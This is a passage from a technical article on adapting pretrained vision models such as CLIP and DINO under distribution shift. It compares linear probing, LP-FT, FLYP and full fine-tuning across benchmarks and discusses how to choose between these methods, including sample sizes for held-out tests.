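Σᵢ −log [exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij)] + Σᵢ −log [exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ji)].

The first sum is small if each image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small if each caption matches its own image better than the other images. At test time, the model compares an image with a caption for each class, as a zero-shot model does but with both encoders updated, so there is no new output layer to train from random weights.

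The table gives the difference between FLYP and full fine-tuning in points, without weight interpolation. Both methods start from the same ViT-B/16 CLIP model.

| Training data | ID difference | OOD difference |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| FMoW | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| iWildCam | +4.1 | +0.6 |

On ImageNet, FLYP has an OOD accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 58.7% for the zero-shot model, while ordinary full fine-tuning does worse than the zero-shot model. So a network can be free to change all its features and still keep, or even improve, its accuracy under shift. But Goyal and colleagues don't report how far the features moved, and FLYP might move them less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

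Unlike CaRot, FLYP doesn't fail when zero-shot accuracy is poor, but its OOD advantage is smaller on FMoW and iWildCam than on ImageNet. On iWildCam, the advantage is also smaller than the 95% interval of ±1.2 on FLYP's score, and most of FLYP's gain was in ID accuracy.

Goyal and colleagues changed one part of FLYP at a time to find out why it works. Replacing the contrastive loss with the usual classification loss, while still training both encoders, lowered iWildCam scores by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD. Freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet.

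Goyal and colleagues also tried to correct an apparent flaw in the loss, which penalizes an image of one zebra for matching the caption of another zebra in the same batch, even though that caption is correct. Removing these penalties lowered accuracy on PatchCamelyon by 1.3 points. They conclude that matching the pretraining procedure exactly seems to matter, but they leave the reason open. The method also requires a model pretrained on images and text, so it doesn't work for networks such as MoCo or DINO.

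### When full fine-tuning fails because of its settings

Full fine-tuning covers a range of methods, since the optimizer and learning rate affect which layers change and by how much. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for 10 epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. In-distribution accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two, while accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

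The choice of optimizer can matter even more. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. If one weight has gradients of about 10 and another of about 0.1, SGD moves the first about 100 times as far, while AdamW moves them by similar amounts.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compares the two optimizers on seven pretrained models and five distribution shifts. It also tests SGD with the embedding layer frozen. In a transformer, the embedding layer is the first layer, which turns small image patches into lists of numbers. It holds about 0.7% of the weights in a ViT-B/16. The experiments used six learning rates for each method, with the final choice based on ID validation accuracy. The table shows the results for the ViT-B/16 CLIP model.

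| Dataset | SGD, ID | AdamW, ID | SGD with frozen embedding, ID | SGD, OOD | AdamW, OOD | SGD with frozen embedding, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Waterbirds | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| DomainNet | 88.8 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 72.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| FMoW (Africa) | 67.0 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 40.7 | 40.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 86.8 | 95.7 | 94.3 |

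Averaged over all seven models and five datasets, OOD accuracy was 72.0% with SGD, 76.0% with AdamW and 76.7% with the frozen embedding. The ID averages were much closer, at 90.3%, 91.5% and 91.3%. On Camelyon17, AdamW was 8.9 points better than SGD in the new hospital but only 0.1 points better ID. The SGD runs on DomainNet were very unstable, with an uncertainty of 18 points on the OOD score.

Large gradients in the first layer seem to be the cause. In the transformers and in ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, the first layer's gradients were much larger than those of the other pretrained layers, so SGD either changed the first layer too much or the rest too little. Freezing that layer removed the problem for SGD but brought no comparable benefit with AdamW, as this explanation predicts. In a controlled test on ResNets, the large gradients appeared after pretraining with AdamW but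 not with SGD.

SGD sometimes does better OOD than AdamW. On Living-17, whose photographs come from ImageNet, it did so with several models pretrained on ImageNet photographs, including ConvNeXt (94.0% against 90.3%). The paper suggests that SGD works well when the task's images are close to the pretraining images. If so, using SGD throughout a comparison could disadvantage full fine-tuning most when the task is far from the pretraining data, which is where, according to the claim, full fine-tuning should win.

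Freezing the first layer is consistent with the findings of Lee and colleagues, who got their best Camelyon17 result by tuning only that layer. They used labelled images from the new hospital, so the layer could adapt to the new staining. With labels only from the training hospitals, large changes to the first layer can fit it more closely to those hospitals' staining.

These results make some earlier evidence against full fine-tuning seem weaker. For example, Singh and colleagues fully fine-tuned a DINO model that scored 81.8% on images from Camelyon17's new hospital, 8.6 points below LP-FT. In the optimizer study, a fully fine-tuned DINO model reached 86.9% on the same dataset with SGD and 91.9% with AdamW. This is not a direct comparison, because the two networks may differ in size and the training recipes differ in other ways. But the 5-point gap between optimizers is more than half the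 size of LP-FT's original lead, and choosing AdamW required no images from the new hospital.

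## Can one tell in advance which method will win?

A team usually has to choose a method before it has labels from the target distribution. It can measure ID accuracy, examine the pretrained features and perhaps collect unlabelled target images. One can test a rule based on these signals by applying it to published experiments with known OOD results and counting how often it picks the better method.

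### Choosing by ID accuracy

The simplest rule is to pick the method with the higher ID accuracy. The table applies this rule to probing and full fine-tuning on the ten shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested. Each lead is full fine-tuning's accuracy minus the probe's.

| Training data | OOD test data | ID lead | OOD lead | Right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 − 49.1 = +7.4 | 32.0 − 36.6 = −4.6 | No |
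| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 − 91.8 = +5.5 | 92.3 − 82.7 = +9.6 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | +5.5 | 82.4 − 85.1 = −2.7 | No |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes | 93.6 − 90.6 = +3.0 | 60.7 − 63.2 = −2.5 | No |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 81.7 − 79.7 = +2.0 | 71.5 − 69.7 = +1.8 | Yes |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | +2.0 | 40.5 − 46.4 = −5.9 | No |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | +2.0 | 27.8 − 45.7 = −17.9 | No |
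| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | +2.0 | 52.4 − 70.6 = −18.2 | No |
| Living-17 | Other subtypes | 97.1 − 96.5 = +0.6 | 77.8 − 82.2 = −4.4 | No |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 84.5 − 89.4 = −4.9 | 55.5 − 79.7 = −24.2 | Yes |

The rule is right on 3 of the 10 shifts. The methods it picks average 61.7% OOD, while always probing gives 66.2% and picking the better of the two methods on each shift would give 67.3%.

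No rule that uses only ID data could be right more than 8 times, and always probing is already right 8 times. The two CIFAR-10 rows have the same training data and the same pretrained network but opposite winners, so any such rule must get one of them wrong. It must also get at least one of the four ImageNet rows wrong.

One refinement is to fine-tune only when full fine-tuning has a large ID lead, since a large lead suggests that the frozen features lack something. On these ten shifts, no cut-off for the lead does better than always probing, and a cut-off of 3.5 points gets 7 right. The largest ID lead in the table is on FMoW, where the probe still won OOD. Living-17 does fit the rule. With the weaker MoCo-v1 network, fine-tuning's ID lead grew from 0.6 to 4 points, and its OOD result changed from a 4.4-point deficit to a 5-point lead.

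The refinement looks better on six other comparisons from earlier sections. Full fine-tuning led ID by 20.3 points on FMoW with CLIP, 6.3 on Camelyon17 with few labels, 4 on Living-17 with MoCo-v1 and 3.6 on iWildCam, and it won OOD on all four. It led ID by only 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on Living-17 with the larger CLIP model, and it lost OOD on both. A cut-off of 3.5 points sorts all six correctly and 13 of 16 overall, compared with 10 for always choosing probing. However, the cut-off comes from the same results it sorts, and iWildCam clears it by only 0.1 points. The size of the ID lead probably helps predict the OOD winner, but 16 overlapping comparisons are too few to set a threshold.

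Adding LP-FT as a third candidate helps more than refining the rule. LP-FT averaged 68.9% on the ten shifts, better than a perfect choice between the other two methods. Choosing by ID accuracy would select it for five shifts, though its ID lead over full fine-tuning is only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Entity-30. On ImageNet, LP-FT and full fine-tuning tie at 81.7% ID accuracy. The chosen methods average about 68.4% OOD if the tie is broken in favor of LP-FT, but 63.4% if it is broken in favor of full fine-tuning. An ID difference too small to measure can therefore change average OOD accuracy by 5 points.

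### The same rules on radar images

The cut-off can be tested on a study that was not used to set it. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) classify activities such as walking and falling from radar images. A moving body changes the frequency of the radar signal it reflects, and a plot of these changes over time can be used as an image. The pretrained network is a small DINOv3 transformer, trained on natural images without labels.

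The study uses two datasets, Glasgow and MAD, recorded with different radars. The adapter in the table is a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions in each pretrained weight matrix and trains about 3% of the weights.

| Test | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, ID | 86.4 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| MAD, ID | 73.3 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| Younger to older people, within Glasgow | 64.7 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
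| New direction of movement, within MAD | 38.2 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Glasgow to MAD | 63.9 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

Full fine-tuning has a large ID lead on both datasets, so both rules choose it every time. It does beat frozen features on the new age group and the new direction of movement, but it scores 33 points lower than they do on the move from Glasgow to MAD. Chelouche and colleagues conclude that ID accuracy alone is not enough to choose an adaptation method.

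For the last three rows, the researchers trained each network on the source data, froze it, and fitted a new output layer to ten labelled target examples per class. The scores therefore show whether source training made the features more or less useful for the target, and are not OOD results in the strict sense. Without those labels, no method did better in the transfer to MAD than always guessing the most common activity, which would be right 29.4% of the time. The researchers also used the same learning rate, 0.0001, for every trained method, so some of full fine-tuning's collapse may come from a poorly chosen learning rate.

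Results on a similar dataset do not reliably predict which method will win either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven methods on DomainNet with six different training domains. Linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, about 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, about 73%. But Kumar and colleagues found linear probing 24 points ahead of full fine-tuning on DomainNet. They used CLIP, sketches as training data, and only the 40 most common classes.

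### Signals from the pretrained model

Low zero-shot accuracy may be a sign that full fine-tuning will win OOD. In the earlier comparisons that started from CLIP, the probe won OOD on ImageNet, where zero-shot accuracy is high, and full fine-tuning won on FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17, where it is poor. But this pattern rests on four datasets, and nobody set a threshold beforehand. A fixed threshold would also be hard to apply across datasets, because chance accuracy on Camelyon17 is 50%, well above CLIP's low but useful 20% on FMoW. The test can't be used for networks such as MoCo and DINO, which have no zero-shot accuracy.

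Another possible signal is how much the target images resemble the pretraining images. Teterwak and colleagues found each target image's nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images and computed the cosine similarity of the two images' features. They then grouped the target images by similarity and measured one fine-tuned model's accuracy in each group. Similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. AlignmentScore, which compares an image with its correct caption, predicted it much better, but calculating it requires the target labels. Neither score identifies the better method, because an image that is hard for every method also gets a low score.

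Transferability scores estimate how well a pretrained model suits a task without fine-tuning it. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, start from the frozen features F and the task labels y. They assume that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and compute the evidence

p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) p(w) dw,

which averages the probability of the labels over all possible output weights w instead of using only the best ones. LogME is the logarithm of this quantity after choosing the noise level and the spread of p(w) to make it as large as possible. Averaging over the weights makes the score less prone to overfitting than the accuracy of a single fitted layer.

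LEEP, an older score, uses the class probabilities from the pretrained model's original output layer. For n task images it is

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ_z(xᵢ),

where θ_z(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to pretraining class z, and P(yᵢ | z) is how often that class goes with label yᵢ in the task data. Suppose a model trained on ImageNet gives a satellite image of a port 70% for "dam" and 30% for "maze". If ports make up 60% of the "dam" weight in the task data and 10% of the "maze" weight, the estimated probability of a port is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. LEEP needs a model pretrained on labelled classes, whereas LogME also works for models pretrained without labels.

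You et al. designed LogME to rank pretrained models so that a team can pick a starting network. It scores the network, so probing and full fine-tuning from the same network get the same score. A team could decide to fine-tune whenever the score is low, but a score computed on ID labels is the same whether the OOD test set is CIFAR-10.1 or STL. The rule would therefore choose the same method for both, a limit it shares with any rule based on ID accuracy.

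Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, come closer to the choice between methods. They ask how far the features should move, and control this by stopping the probe early in LP-FT. Their measure is the average initial energy,

E = average of ‖e_y − p₀‖,

where p₀ holds the class probabilities when fine-tuning begins and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, E is 0.71 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 50%, and 0.14 if it gives 90%. Under some approximations, the average movement of the features is at most a constant times E. A long probing stage therefore leaves little energy for changing the features, and no probing leaves a lot.

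The probe's training accuracy roughly indicates how much energy remains. The table compares full fine-tuning with LP-FT after 200 epochs of probing. The "best stop" column uses the number of probing epochs that gave the best validation accuracy.

| Pretraining and task | Probe's training accuracy | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Best stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 labels, Flowers | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
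| CIFAR-10 labels, CIFAR-100 | 11.7 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| MoCo, CIFAR-100 | 56.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| MoCo, Flowers | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 labels, STL | 75.2 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| MoCo, STL | 91.9 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |

A very low training accuracy correctly indicates that the features must change a lot, as on Flowers, where LP-FT lost almost 17 points. Accuracies in the middle of the range don't reliably predict which method will win. LP-FT won on tasks with training accuracies of 56% and 60% but lost on one with 75%. These percentages are hard to compare because the tasks have different numbers of classes.

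All these scores are ID accuracies. Ren and colleagues call the choice of energy "rather heuristic" and recommend trying several probing lengths and comparing validation accuracy. They leave open how to measure the mismatch between pretraining and task in advance. Under distribution shift, choosing the probing length on ID validation data has the same problem as the back-test.

### Signals from unlabelled target images

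A rule that uses unlabelled images from the target can exceed the limit on ID-only rules, because these images differ between CIFAR-10.1 and STL. The most developed method of this kind uses agreement, the share of images on which two models make the same prediction. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line across many neural networks, ID and OOD agreement between pairs of networks lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team can find the line from agreement and use it to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

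The line is straight after the transformation Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ID images and 75% of OOD images, and another pair on 80% and 60%. These two points give a = 0.96 and b = −0.55. A model with 85% ID accuracy should then have an OOD accuracy of about 67%.

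This doesn't settle the choice of method. If the team fits a single rising line to probes and fully fine-tuned models together, the model with higher ID accuracy always gets the higher OOD estimate, so the team is still choosing by ID accuracy. It would need a separate line for each method. That seems possible in principle, since Kumar and colleagues found that on Living-17 the probes and LP-FT models lay above the line for full fine-tuning.

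*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) provides part of what is needed to predict which method will win. It finds that the agreement and accuracy lines match for both probed and fully fine-tuned CLIP models, provided that the copies of a model start with different random output layers. Changing only the order of the training data, or the subset used, leaves the copies too similar on OOD images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy estimates had an average relative error of 15% with random output layers and 37% with reordered data. LP-FT may therefore be harder to assess this way, because its copies all begin from a trained probe.

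The reported estimation errors for image tasks cover only linear probes on CLIP, and they are large compared with many accuracy gaps between training methods. On FMoW, the better of two versions of the estimation method had a relative error of 7.3%, or 2.7 points for a probe with 36.6% accuracy. The gap between probing and full fine-tuning was 4.6 points. On ImageNetV2, the error was 8.4%, or about 6 points, and the gap was 1.8 points. Errors varied more for estimates based on a model's own confidence, and one such method's relative error ranged from 3% on ImageNetV2 to 84% on the product pictures in OfficeHome.

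Agreement also fails on some of the shifts where full fine-tuning has done well. The study excluded Camelyon17 and iWildCam from its main error table because their agreement trends were too weak. A team can at least detect this failure without labels, since the estimate shouldn't be trusted if the agreements don't fall on a line.

*Neural Coherence* (2025) also uses unlabelled target images, and needs only a few. It compares the statistics of a network's activations on source and target data to choose among checkpoints saved during pretraining. The tests use ImageNet as the source and pictures of food, plants and wildlife as targets. The method does not choose how to adapt the selected checkpoint.

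No published study seems to have tested a predictor of which method will win OOD. In slides on their 2022 paper, Kumar and colleagues list as an open question what to do when linear probing is "not so good".

### A procedure for choosing

Without a reliable predictor, the best option is to compare the methods directly on a shift that resembles the expected one. Suppose a team has labelled slides from five hospitals and wants a classifier for a sixth. It should compare at least probing, LP-FT and full fine-tuning from the same pretrained network. It should tune each with equal care, using AdamW for the trained methods, the same image augmentation for all, and a similar range of settings for each.

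The team should train on three hospitals, choose the settings on a fourth and score the result on the fifth, then rotate until each hospital has served as the test set. A random split of the slides would put every hospital in both the training and test sets, so it would only measure ID accuracy. With six learning rates, the full rotation takes 30 training runs for full fine-tuning and 30 for LP-FT, while the probes take little compute. The satellite team could hold out regions in the same way, and a wildlife survey team could hold out cameras.

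In this comparison, the number of hospitals matters more than the number of images. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win at all five hospitals about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). Even a win at all five is therefore only moderate evidence, and the team should look at the size of the gap at each hospital and the results at the worst hospital, as well as the average.

The team should also check whether the frozen features contain information about the hospital by training a linear classifier to predict the hospital from them. It should do this within one class at a time, so that the classifier can't use differences in disease rates, and keep each patient's images on the same side of the train/test split. With five equally represented hospitals, chance accuracy is 20%.

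A high score on the site test is a warning but not a reason to fine-tune, since an output layer may not use the site information. If disease rates differ between hospitals, the team can balance the classes within each one and see whether accuracy on the held-out hospital improves. The team can also repeat the site test on the fully fine-tuned features to see whether training strengthened or weakened the site signature.

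If the methods perform similarly on held-out data, LP-FT is a reasonable default because of its average performance on the ten shifts, though it did worse than full fine-tuning on Camelyon17 with CLIP.

### How many target labels are enough?

A small labelled sample from the target is better evidence than any stand-in. The team should run both models on the same images, because the comparison then depends only on images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If p is the share of such images and d is the true difference in accuracy, the number of images needed is roughly

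n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p − d²) / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, which finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the probability of detecting a real difference of size d.

Suppose that only the fully fine-tuned model is right on 12.5% of the images, and only the probe is right on another 7.5%. Then p is 0.20, d is 0.05, and n = 7.84 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 images. If the models' accuracies were 60% and 65%, comparing them on separate sets of images would take about 1,470 images for each model.

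| True difference in accuracy | Images needed if p = 20% | Images needed if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 150 | 310 |

The team does not need to label all of these images. When two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so the image does not help show which is better. The team can run both models on 620 unlabelled images and label only those where the predictions differ. In a two-class task such as tumour detection, about 124 images would need labels. With more classes the number is somewhat higher, because the models can also make different mistakes. This method works only for comparing the models. Estimating either model's accuracy still requires labels for a random sample.

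The formula assumes that the images are independent, but patches from one slide or pictures from one camera tend to share errors. Suppose the 620 images are 31 patches from each of 20 slides, and the difference in correctness has a correlation of 0.1 within a slide. The required number of images then grows by a factor of 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4, to about 2,480 patches from 80 slides. Taking only a few patches from each of many slides would require far fewer labels.

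The team could also use target labels to choose the learning rate and stopping time. When Kumar and colleagues did this, the winner changed only on FMoW, though on STL the probe's lead shrank from 2.7 to 0.6 points. The team would then need a second sample for the final score, because a score on the images used to choose settings would be biased.

### When a held-out domain misleads

A held-out domain is useful only if it differs from the training data in the way that the real target will. In the radar results, for example, a team with the Glasgow data could hold out the older participants, see full fine-tuning lead by 17 points, and choose it. On the radar and setting used for MAD, full fine-tuning would then be 33 points behind the frozen features. Holding out a direction of movement within MAD would also have favoured full fine-tuning, by 43 points.

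Sometimes the same method wins on every held-out domain. When Kumar and colleagues trained on DomainNet sketches, the probe beat full fine-tuning by 32 points on photographs, 24 on paintings and 16 on clip art, so the result on any one of these domains would have correctly predicted the winner on the other two. But when they trained on ImageNet, full fine-tuning won on ImageNetV2 and the probe won on ImageNet-Sketch.

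A held-out site may share equipment with the training sites. Three of the five Dutch centres in the lymph node data used the same scanner model, so holding out one of them would test new patients and perhaps new staining, but not a new scanner. A team that expects a new scanner should hold out all the hospitals that use the same scanner model together, even though this leaves fewer separate tests.

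Pretraining data can bias the comparison too. If the pretraining set included unlabelled images from the held-out hospital but none from the real target, the frozen features will perform better in the test than in use. The MoCo-TP network probably had this advantage on FMoW. For models trained on web images, a team often can't check for such overlap, but it can favour held-out images collected after pretraining ended.
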